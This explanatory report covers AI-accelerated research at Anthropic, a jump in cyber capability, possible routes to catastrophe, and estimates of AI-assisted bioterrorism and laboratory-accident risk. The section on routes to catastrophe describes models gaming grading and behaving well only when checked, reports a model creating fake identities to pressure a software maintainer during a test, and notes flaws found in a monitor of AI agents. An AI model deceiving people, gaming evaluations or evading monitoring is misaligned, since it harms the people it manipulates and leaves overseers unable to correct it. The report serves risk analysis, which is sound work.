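Outsiders normally see a model only when a company releases it, but METR got a much earlier view for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave the evaluators test scores for unreleased models, time with its researchers and internal measurements from training, but did not let them try the unreleased models. The work took 11 weeks and included about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the assessment, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment beyond free use of Anthropic's models.

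Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or three times the old rate. The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the same scores gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

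At 1.9 times the old rate, one year brings as much progress as 1.9 years did before, a jump of 0.9 years. The range from 1.1 to 2.9 gives a jump of five weeks to almost two years. Even the top of that range is far below the ten-year jumps that AI Impacts counted in other technologies. But those were mostly single events, and if Anthropic's faster pace continues, it will add nearly a year of extra progress every year.

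The case for a lasting acceleration is weaker without the unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, acknowledges that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump at Claude Mythos, with the same rate of progress before and after. The internal models make this reading much harder to defend, and including them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. The evidence that best distinguishes a single jump from a lasting acceleration is therefore the last to reach the public.

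Some of the evidence may never become public. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to withhold confidential details that might help its competitors speed up. Bot Mutiny reports that the redactions covered estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Readers can check that the public scores are consistent with a doubling, but they have to trust METR for much of the rest.

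### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, did not explain the change. It tentatively estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. If that estimate is right, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate.

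A doubling of overall progress requires a much greater increase in research effort, as Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment. Models improve through better methods and more training compute. Suppose each contributes half of the progress. If compute keeps growing as before, methods have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, the rate of discovery $D$ depends on labour $L$ and experiments $K$:

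$$D \propto \sqrt{L \times K}$$

Tripling $D$ with the same $K$ requires nine times as much $L$. Cotra gives a range of four to nine times for this step. Since new ideas also get harder to find as the easy ones run out, Cotra guesses that AI must now be making researchers about ten times as productive, and calls this estimate very uncertain.

Anthropic's staff put the figure at 12 times, on average, in informal polls in October. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, and its May review (METR, 2026) had already found that an earlier staff survey provided little information about overall risk, partly because of its small sample and the way it framed the questions. Cotra's formula also assumes that extra labour can partly make up for a shortage of experiments. Whitfill and Wu's data could not settle whether it can, and if labour cannot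 replace experiments at all, no number of AI researchers would double the pace. If METR's 80% is roughly right, the shortage of computing has not been that severe so far. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

Anthropic's researchers disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI. According to Brinsa, one told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI's help they now try far more. Another said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

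AI that makes experiments quick to set up can greatly speed up a company without having important ideas of its own. Consistent with this, METR also heard at Anthropic that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, although researchers described "signs of life". The feedback loop in the models of an intelligence explosion also needs AI to take over the remaining work, and it is much less clear that this is happening.

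### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress. One way to meet it is with a model that could replace all of the company's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the other is for Anthropic to "observe or expect" two years of baseline progress in one year, with automation plausibly responsible for a substantial part of it. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic disclosed in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The day before, it had judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain.

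Including expectations is sensible because by the time test scores show a faster trend, the research behind it is already finished. Anthropic acknowledges in its filing that it had previously failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. But outsiders can't check an expectation without the forecasts behind it, and Anthropic has not said which future models it means or how much acceleration it expects from them.

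In August, Anthropic reported that AI was speeding up its progress by less than a factor of two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version of the same report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged that the models of 15 July had plausibly crossed the threshold, but agreed that catastrophic risk from them was low. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed it.

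### A threshold crossed between two generations

The clearest recent case of an abrupt result is in hacking. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, built a simulated company network called Zero Energy without deliberately planting a way in. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) compared those two OpenAI models with their predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. Experts had spent five months building the network. Shanklin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* that AISI had expected it to hold "for a lot longer".

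Some of the test conditions favoured the models. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the network had no security team watching it, that AISI had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The result is therefore closer to a measure of what the model could do for someone who had bypassed its safeguards. It does not show that a member of the public could use the released version to break into a real company.

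A pass-or-fail test can show that a model has passed a threshold and roughly when, but not how large the jump was, because that has to be measured against an earlier rate of progress. GPT-5.6 Sol scored zero on this test, so there is no earlier rate to use.

Small numbers of runs can also make a change look larger than it was. A model with a true success rate of 78% would pass 12 independent runs in a row about 5% of the time, and one with a true rate of 26% would fail 10 in a row about as often. With only 10 or so runs per model, results of 0% and 100% could therefore come from a true rise of about 50 percentage points, which would still be a huge change for one generation.

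Graded tests help here. An earlier AISI network took 32 steps to break into completely, and before Claude Mythos Preview no model had managed it. Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts, but it completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, as AISI reports. Going from no complete attacks to some made a headline, but progress per step was much less dramatic. For the newer models, the security company Irregular published graded results in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, which can stand beside the results from Zero Energy:

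| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Zero Energy, completed runs | 0% | 100% |
| FrontierCyber, easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, elite | 0% | 0% |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |

Scores roughly doubled on most of these tests and rose more than fourfold on one, so the result on Zero Energy was not just an effect of all-or-nothing scoring. Neither model solved any of the elite challenges, which suggests that they had plenty of room to improve. The difficulty labels seem rough, since GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones. Even these scores aren't enough to express the jump as years of progress at the earlier rate, which would require results from several earlier models on the same tests.

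### From a faster AI to a catastrophe

A jump harms people only if something else follows. Published accounts describe four main routes, which can combine.

In the simplest case, safeguards and laws come too late. Companies design safeguards for the models they expect, and governments write rules for the models they have seen. If a law takes two years to pass and AI progresses at twice the old rate, the law will apply to models two years beyond those lawmakers had in mind. A company may also use a model internally for months before the public hears of it. Brinsa argues that if such a model helps to build its successor, the delay is the window "in which oversight either happens or doesn't".

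The hacking results are a good test of this route, and they give some grounds for hope. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI recognised that it could not rule out its own "Critical" level of cyber capability, and it scaled up its testing of safeguards and security. The warning came early enough for OpenAI to respond, but other organisations had less notice. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, after the AISI result, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre told them to reassess their resilience now. OpenAI's safeguards also do little once a comparable open-weight model exists, because anyone can download it and try to remove its protections. In its 2025 evaluations, AISI found that open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the best models, and the gap had since narrowed.

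On another route, one company or state gains a decisive lead, one so large that nobody can resist what it does with its AI. Suppose a developer is six months ahead of its rivals, then doubles its pace while they continue at the old rate. A year later it is 18 months ahead, measured at the old rate. MacAskill and Moorhouse discuss ways in which fast progress could concentrate power like this. But rivals can hire away the leader's staff or copy its published methods. Anthropic's reason for its redactions is evidence that leads are fragile, since hiding the details would have little point if other developers couldn't use them.

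People could also lose control of the AI itself. Training that rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people may teach them to game the grading. While models are weak, their developers can catch and correct this. A much more capable model might behave well whenever it expects a check, then use its access to computers and money to prevent anyone from correcting it. A jump would leave developers with fewer intermediate models to practise on than gradual progress would.

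There is evidence that models sometimes do things nobody authorised and that the systems for noticing this have had gaps, both of which are parts of this route. Bot Mutiny reports that Claude Mythos 5 created fake identities during an AISI test to pressure a real software maintainer to approve malicious code, though AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. METR and the research organisation Redwood Research found vulnerabilities in the system that OpenAI was using in July to monitor its own AI agents. OpenAI has since patched the ones that affected live systems. Neither case came close to a catastrophe, and deceiving one programmer is much easier than defeating every attempt at shutdown. Still, Anthropic has warned investors that it "may lose visibility" into parts of its own research as AI does more of it.

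The remaining route is the faster weapons research that MacAskill and Moorhouse expect. It does not require an AI to misbehave, since the system may do exactly what its user wants. Weapons research would probably speed up less than AI research, because physical experiments take time however quickly someone plans them. Any deaths would come from an epidemic or from drones, so they count towards those risks and not towards the jump.

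Only the second of these routes depends on one developer being far ahead. The other three could result from fast progress everywhere, with no break in the trend, so finding no jump is less reassuring than it might seem.

### Forecasts of speed and of harm

On 6 November 2026, the day after METR published its assessment, Cotra calculated that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence, or AI far beyond human ability, within a year. Whether the acceleration will compound is the point in dispute. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolated Anthropic's internal data and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. Extrapolations like these assume that no new obstacle appears, but many fast trends in the past have ended.

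Both of these forecasts are about capability. Mowshowitz also forecasts harm, saying without giving a number that self-improvement this quick would probably kill everyone, though it might go well. People who agree on how likely such an explosion is can still disagree about the danger. Someone who gave it a 20% chance would put the risk of a takeover by that route at 2% if they thought one explosion in ten would lead to a takeover, and at 10% if they thought one in two would.

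Bot Mutiny reports that METR itself gave reasons why the acceleration could be smaller than it looks. Factors other than AI may explain more of it, and Anthropic's earlier progress may have been unusually slow. Either would weaken the case for such early dates.

The record of forecasts for 2026 still gives the early dates some support. In January, Cotra's median forecast for the longest time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, and by early March that already seemed much too low. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Mowshowitz, compared with METR's estimate of about two. Both forecasts erred by being too low, which is a reason to give short timelines more weight than these forecasters did a year ago. But both were about how quickly AI improves, and a good record on that is weak evidence of how likely a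 takeover would be afterwards.

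## Estimating the risk that someone deliberately causes an epidemic

No known deliberate attack has caused an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths, so researchers cannot estimate this risk by counting past cases. They instead combine estimates of how much biological knowledge AI has, what people can do with its help, how many of those people would attempt an attack, how often an attempt would start an epidemic, and how many people would die. Nearly all measurements cover the first two. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) pointed out that access to information is only one part of this chain, and that the evidence did not yet include detailed models of how it affects the rest. Such models now exist, but most of their numbers still come from expert judgment.

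### Written tests

Written tests provide the cheapest evidence. The Virology Capabilities Test, for instance, covers practical troubleshooting of laboratory experiments. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model did better on it than 94% of expert virologists answering questions in their own specialties. Luca Righetti, who has studied AI's effect on biological risk, explains in a post for METR (2026) how results like this made the tests less useful. When AI did worse than experts, companies could use the scores to help rule out a serious risk. AI now beats experts on most of these tests, so the scores no longer help rule that risk out, but they don't establish that it is serious either.

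Part of the reason is that a test question includes all the information needed and has a known right answer. A beginner in a laboratory may not know what to ask, may describe the problem badly and may not notice that the reply is wrong. Tests of professional work can also be less ambiguous than the work itself. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* warns that tests built around images chosen for scientific papers may miss the ambiguity of ordinary laboratory work, which includes failed experiments and conflicting observations.

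*AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) introduces a review of this literature that focuses mainly on the gap between what such evaluations measure and an estimate of real-world risk. The gap is partly a difference in units, since a test score is the share of questions answered correctly, while a risk is a number of disasters or deaths a year. Converting a score into a risk estimate requires assumptions about who uses the AI, what they want and what else might stop them, and a biology test contains no information about any of these.

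### Forecasts that start from test scores

To address the gap, the Forecasting Research Institute's July 2025 study asked 46 experts and 22 superforecasters (generalists with a record of unusually accurate predictions) to estimate the annual risk, in 2028, of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. They then estimated it again under 13 assumptions about what AI could do. The median expert estimate rose from 0.3% to 1.5% under the assumption that AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. The superforecasters' answers were similar.

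AI had already met that condition by the time the study came out. The institute worked with SecureBio, a biosecurity research organisation, and found that o3 matched a top team of virologists. Most participants had not expected this until after 2030. AI had probably also met a second condition, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats. Other conditions were that AI enabled 10% or 50% of non-experts to make a live virus in a real laboratory. The largest laboratory trial so far found nothing close to that.

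The median expert put the annual risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to do this. With safeguards, the estimate fell to 0.4%, which removes about nine-tenths of the increase over the baseline. The experts based the lower estimate on companies keeping their best models closed and protecting them against misuse, and on the law requiring suppliers of synthetic genetic material to screen their customers and orders. It is therefore a poor guide to a world where anyone can download a comparable model.

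Oddly, the experts attached slightly less risk to half of all non-experts being able to make a live virus than to an AI getting a high test score, although the first is much closer to an actual attack. They may have reasoned that an AI able to match top virologists would help skilled attackers as well as beginners. Or people may be unable to distinguish reliably between a 1.25% risk and a 1.5% risk of something that has never happened, in which case the forecasts give little more than the rough size of the risk.

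### Trials of people with and without AI

A controlled trial gives AI to some people and withholds it from others, then measures how much better the first group does. This improvement is called uplift. Early trials found little of it. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes an OpenAI trial of 100 people in which those with GPT-4 did only slightly better than those with the internet alone, a difference that could be due to chance. The research organisation RAND likewise found no significant difference between attack plans that teams wrote with and without AI. Both trials tested models that are now far out of date.

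The newer trials differ widely in size and in what they asked people to do. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists most of them, including the two smallest here:

| Trial | Participants | Kind of task | Overall result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | 8 | Laboratory | No evidence of uplift |
| Pilot trial, 2025 | 10 | Laboratory | Leaned towards AI, but too small to be informative |
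| Active Site, 2026 | 153 | Laboratory, over eight weeks | 5.2% finished with AI and 6.6% without |
| Scale AI and SecureBio, 2026 | 57 | On a computer, up to 13 hours | 4.16 times as accurate with AI |
| Reflection, 2026 | 20 | Written plan | Median score of zero with either of two AI models |

The Active Site trial is the most important of these because it is by far the largest done in a laboratory. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without teachers on tasks that model part of the work of producing a virus. The AI models had no safety filters, so the trial tested the models'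 abilities rather than the companies' safeguards.

Four people with AI completed the three core tasks, as did five people without it. The difference is not statistically significant, but with so few successes, the result is compatible with a large effect in either direction. The 95% confidence interval for the chance of success with AI runs from about a quarter of the chance without it to 2.62 times that chance. Given that 6.6% succeeded without AI, this is a range of about 2% to 17%.

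Hong and colleagues' more detailed results were more favorable to AI. People with AI got further at 21 of the 22 steps they tracked. Pooling all the tasks gave a best estimate of a 1.4-fold increase in success on a typical task, though the interval again included no effect. During the trial, people with AI came to think it was helping them less, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource.

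*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect on work done entirely at a computer. Across eight sets of problems, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four sets with expert scores. The experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so this doesn't mean that the novices had become more skilled. AI alone often did better than the novices using it, which suggests that many of them would have done better by trusting it more.

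Some of what looked like a lack of practical skill in the Active Site trial was a lack of good advice. This weakens the obvious reading of the two trials, that AI supplies knowledge while laboratory work depends on practical skill that nobody can pick up from text. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) went back through the participants' conversations and notebooks and found that the AI had often given wrong advice on a planning step that needed no manual skill. In the original count, 56 people had got through this step on one task, and only 12 of them (21%) then succeeded at the bench. On the new count only 29 had got through it, so the success rate at the bench could have been as high as 41%. Those 29 were probably abler than average, so the others might have done worse even with good advice. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no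 longer make these mistakes.

That makes the null result hard to apply to current models. Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running, and the results appeared six months after it ended. Righetti proposes running a similar trial about every six months. The first trial cost $1.9 million, which is little compared with what AI companies spend, and Righetti considers a shortage of skilled staff a bigger obstacle than money.

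The trials also leave out experts, who might be the most dangerous group. All of the trials in the table that describe their participants tested novices. Testing whether AI helps a team of experts do something new would be much harder, because there are fewer experts to recruit, there is no agreed measure of success, and the research itself could be hazardous.

### How the laboratory results changed the forecasts

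Before the Active Site results came out, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median prediction was that 27% of the people with AI would finish the core tasks, but only 5.2% did. The virologists were furthest off, at 40%, and the superforecasters were closest, at 16%. Forecasters therefore underestimated by years how soon AI would match experts on a test, and greatly overestimated how much it would help beginners in a laboratory.

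After learning the result, 26 of the 65 people who answered a second survey lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. These figures include both accidental and deliberate releases, so the estimate for deliberate attacks alone would be lower.

In the institute's earlier study, the median expert's estimate rose to 1.5% on the condition that AI matched the top virologists. AI had already done so by the time of the first of these surveys, so if people responded to test scores in that way, the new baseline should have been well above 0.3%. The two groups of respondents were different, and the later question also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage, but a broader question should raise the estimate if anything. People probably overstate how much a hypothetical result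 would change their minds. The 1.5% is therefore weak evidence of what experts believe now, even though AI has met the condition.

The median also doesn't show how much respondents disagreed. In the first survey, the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. The range narrowed considerably after respondents saw the trial result and each other's forecasts. They may have learned something or moved towards the group.

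Parry and colleagues then asked how a stronger result would change the forecast. If a repeat of the trial found that 25% of people with AI succeeded and 5% of those without, the median forecast of an outbreak rose to 0.7%. If half of the participants succeeded, it rose to 1.3%. On these figures, a tenfold increase in laboratory success raises the risk about fourfold. The respondents didn't expect such results soon, though. Their median forecast was that 7% of people with AI would succeed in a 2026 trial and 11% in a 2030 trial. Given how badly the earlier group had underestimated AI's progress, those figures could easily prove too low.

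### From ability to expected deaths

The model in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, which Righetti wrote for the research nonprofit GovAI, estimates each part of the chain separately. It covers only individuals and very small groups, so attacks by states and larger organisations would come on top. In outline, the annual probability of an epidemic is

$$P \approx N \times a \times e$$

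where $N$ is the number of people who could make a suitable virus without anyone stopping them, $a$ is the share of them who would try in a given year, and $e$ is the share of attempts that start an epidemic. Multiplying $P$ by the deaths in such an epidemic gives the expected deaths a year.

Righetti compares a baseline with a future in which AI passes two thresholds. One is that a trial finds an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates able to make a complex virus. The other is that a panel of experts judges AI-assisted attack plans to be satisfactory. Most of the figures below are the model's own, but the time between attempts comes from working backwards, by dividing $P$ by $e$:

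| | Baseline | AI past both thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| People able to make a virus without being stopped | 89,000 | 981,000 |
| Attempts that start an epidemic | 20% | 20% |
| Annual probability of an epidemic | 0.15% | 1.0% |
| Implied time between attempts | About 130 years | About 20 years |
| Expected deaths a year | 2,000 | 14,000 |

The number of capable people rises elevenfold, but the risk rises only about sevenfold because, under the model's assumptions, people with advanced biology training are the most likely to try, and most of the newly capable people lack that training. The forecasters in the follow-up survey also expected risk to rise less than in proportion to skill, with a fourfold increase for a tenfold gain in success. This is fairly close to Righetti's result, considering how different the methods are and that Righetti's scenario also includes help with planning.

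The 12,000 expected deaths a year that AI adds imply about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic, but the model's own figure is 2.5 million, with a range from 100,000 to 10 million. The gap probably arises because the headline results are medians from many simulated runs. Expected harm is the average, which is higher than the median when the range is this lopsided. With AI past both thresholds, simulated annual deaths range from 1,200 to 305,000, with a median of 14,000. If they follow a lognormal curve, the skewed shape that comes from multiplying uncertain quantities together, the average would be roughly four times the median, or nearly 60,000. The 14,000 is therefore a low figure for ranking this scenario by expected deaths, although the 1.0% probability is unaffected.

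Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and supplied their own numbers. Their median estimates of the annual probability were 0.1% for the baseline and 0.6% with AI, or 2,000 and 8,000 deaths a year. These are close to Righetti's results, but the reviewers worked within the same framework, so their agreement is weaker evidence that the framework is right. Even within the framework, the uncertainty is large. Righetti's range for the annual probability with AI is 0.15% to 13%. If AI also helped people find new viruses that could cause an epidemic, the central estimate would rise to 50,000 deaths a year.

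The Active Site trial gives a rough check on whether AI had passed the first threshold by mid-2025. Success was 1.4 percentage points lower with AI, whereas the threshold requires a gain of 10 points. This makes it unlikely that AI had passed the threshold, but doesn't quite rule it out, because the top of the confidence interval, at about 17%, allows a gain of that size. The trial also doesn't closely match the threshold, since most participants hadn't graduated and their tasks modelled only part of the work.

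Trials can narrow down how many people are capable of an attack, but no experiment can measure how many of them would attempt one. The result depends just as directly on this second number, since halving it halves the risk. Righetti had to estimate it from past cases, rare events in other fields and expert opinion. The probability that an attempt starts an epidemic is also hard to estimate, because there have been no epidemics of this kind.

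### What AI companies find

AI companies have the best access to their own models, but their published trials tend to be small. Zhang and colleagues report that Anthropic's trials of novices planning to acquire a biological weapon contributed to its decision to apply stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* reports an effect of 2.53 times for Opus 4 and 1.70 times for the weaker Sonnet 4. Anthropic's laboratory trial found no evidence of uplift among its eight participants. The larger trials showed the same pattern, with clear gains in planning and little gain in laboratory work.

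*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), by the AI developer Reflection, describes a narrower test in which ten novices used Reflection's Beam and ten used an existing model, Kimi K3, to write a plan for a dangerous laboratory task. Nine of the Beam group and eight of the Kimi group scored zero. Reflection acknowledges that the trial was too small for statistical significance and involved no laboratory work.

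Comparing a new model with an existing one is reasonable for a company deciding whether to release it, because someone who can already use the old model gains only the difference. But it's a poor way to track total risk. If each of five successive models gave 20% more help than the last, every increase would look modest, but the fifth would give about two and a half times as much help as the model that preceded all five.

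Companies can also see what people use their models for. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases, three involving viruses and two involving toxins, in which people used Claude for work that could support biological weapons. All five involved professional researchers in places where Anthropic does not offer its service, and several had links to state programmes. Anthropic banned accounts in every case, but some of the people in one case returned within days.

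The help Claude gave varied widely. In one case, safeguards on the stronger models had limited a researcher to older, weaker ones, and Anthropic judged the help mostly clerical. In another, a recent model drafted a complete funding application in about an hour. The two toxin projects went ahead largely unhindered because Anthropic's filter targets beginners seeking known weapons, and these projects involved trained scientists working on new compounds that could just as easily have become medicines.

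Anthropic did not claim that any of these researchers intended harm or treat the cases as a sign of an imminent attack. But Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed the report before its release, called the findings "chilling", according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. Anthropic's more cautious reading fits the evidence better. When the company checked 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states, it found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science.

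The cases can't provide a rate for a model like Righetti's, because Anthropic chose its most notable examples, can't count misuse it failed to detect, and sees only its own customers. The trials and the GovAI model are mostly about people acting alone, many of them with little training, whereas the people Anthropic caught were professionals with laboratories and, in some cases, state support. AI may help such professionals proportionally less, since they already know a lot, but any help adds to a much higher level of skill.

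Anthropic's tests clearly showed that its 2025 models, such as Claude Opus 4, could not give a sophisticated user meaningful help with dangerous research, but the company says it can no longer give that assurance for its current models. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) describes a survey of more than 100 national security experts, in which 70% thought that AI meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a biological weapon or will do so within two to three years. Most of these experts therefore agree on the direction of the risk, but their answers are compatible with an estimate of either 0.2% or 2% a year.

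### The case that the risk is low

Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out that warnings about biological attacks using AI rest on limited evidence, because no such attack has happened. Anthropic itself describes the danger as low-probability but high-impact, and some sceptics think even this overstates it.

The philosopher David Thorstad has made one of the most detailed sceptical cases. In *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*, Thorstad (2023) examines Toby Ord's estimate in *The Precipice* that engineered pandemics have a one in 30 chance of causing an existential catastrophe (human extinction or a collapse from which civilisation never recovers) by 2100. Thorstad finds that Ord's arguments mostly restate facts sceptics already accept, without showing why the probability should be so high.

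The forecasts above give Thorstad some support. Ord's estimate of one in 30, spread evenly over 80 years, is about 0.04% a year. If the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths is 0.3%, about one in seven of these epidemics would have to end in existential catastrophe to match his estimate. That is very hard to believe when the GovAI model's range for deaths stops at 10 million, roughly 0.1% of the world's population. Ord could reply that the danger will grow as biotechnology improves, so most of the risk lies later in the century.

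But an estimate that is far too high for the risk of extinction can be about right for the risk of 100,000 deaths. A reader commenting on *Still no strong evidence that LLMs increase bioterrorism risk* notes that Thorstad writes mostly about extinction, and that AI could make a very deadly pandemic more likely even if the risk of extinction stayed tiny. Of Thorstad's arguments, only those about past failures, practical skill and motive are relevant to the risk of 100,000 deaths.

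Past biological weapons programmes have a poor record. The Soviet programme employed about 9,000 scientists at its height, but an expert whom Thorstad quotes concluded that in 20 years it never produced a weapon that would have changed the outcome of a battle. The Aum Shinrikyo cult had money and trained members, but its attempt at a biological weapon failed. Thorstad also cites research by Catherine Jefferson and colleagues, who expect any real attack to be crude and to kill far fewer people than in the usual scenarios.

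These failures are good evidence that the work is difficult. The Soviet example is less relevant than it seems, because an army wants a weapon that it can control and that works quickly, while someone who wants to cause an epidemic may care about neither. The absence of a past catastrophe is even weaker evidence. The chance of 50 years passing without such an epidemic is 93% at the GovAI baseline of 0.15% a year and 61% at 1.0% a year, so 50 years without one would favour the lower figure by a factor of only about 1.5.

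Both sides of the debate over practical skill can cite the Active Site trial. Sceptics can point out that more than nine in ten novices failed even with AI. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) reply in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that the phrase "tacit knowledge" covers both basic laboratory technique, which thousands of students learn every year in weeks or months, and expert judgment about unfamiliar problems, which takes years and is a real barrier. They argue that the simplest route to causing harm requires only basic technique.

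The length of the trial supports part of this reply. Its thirty-nine four-hour sessions add up to 156 hours, or about four weeks of full-time work, with no teacher. A determined person could spend much longer. But participants with the whole internet and a fully equipped laboratory mostly failed at tasks that only modelled the real work, so the barrier for beginners is considerable. This barrier also seems to be the part of the sceptics' case that AI progress is most likely to weaken, since newer models no longer make some of the errors that held people back.

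Readers made a related objection to Thorstad's use of expert doubts about amateur biology. They argued that nobody today could have data on what an amateur will be able to do in 2085, so the lack of evidence is not reassuring. This is fair, but it would apply to almost any imagined technology, and it gives no reason to choose one probability over another.

Sceptics have a stronger case on motive. Ord argues that as more people gain access to a technology, the chance rises that one of them wants to do enormous harm. Thorstad replies that Ord's main example, the group Aum Shinrikyo, did not seek to destroy humanity. An uncontrollable epidemic would not serve the political aims of most violent groups and could well kill their own supporters. Wider access to biotechnology also gives better tools to the many people who work on vaccines and detection.

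The motive is already extremely rare in the GovAI model, whose baseline figures imply that only about one capable person in 12 million would make an attempt in a given year. If the true rate were ten times lower, the annual risk with AI past both thresholds would be 0.1% instead of 1.0%. Anthropic's cases don't help settle the rate, because the company did not establish that anyone involved wanted to hurt people. Someone confident that almost nobody with the skill would use it to cause an epidemic can therefore accept every trial result and still put the risk far below the published estimates.

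## Estimating the risk of an accident with an engineered organism

To estimate the risk of an accident, we need to know how much work laboratories do with dangerous organisms and how often that work goes wrong. Because an accident can start an epidemic without anyone intending it, we don't need to know what share of capable people would attempt an attack, which is the hardest number to estimate in the GovAI model of deliberate attacks. Scientists have reported infections caught in laboratories since 1897, according to *A Review of Laboratory-Acquired Infections in the Asia-Pacific*, so there are past cases to count. Past accident rates are also a better guide to the future than past attacks, because in an accident nobody is trying to defeat the safety rules.

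### What the incident records contain

*Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories*, a 2026 review, cites a study that found 309 incidents between 2000 and 2021, eight of them fatal. Staff failing to follow procedures correctly was a factor in 69.3% of the incidents. Experience doesn't always prevent accidents. In *Laboratory-acquired infections in Canada from 2016 to 2021*, El Jaouhari, Striha and colleagues (2022) describe nine infections, mostly in highly educated people who had worked with such organisms for years. Six of the nine involved *Salmonella* or *E. coli*, which can make people ill but won't start a pandemic. Most recorded incidents are similar, and the infection usually doesn't spread beyond the worker.

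The records are incomplete, and nobody knows how many cases are missing. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016*, a 2022 catalogue of the more serious cases, reports that every earlier list has gaps, partly because the lists rely on laboratories to report their own mistakes. An infected worker may also have mild symptoms and never learn where the infection came from.

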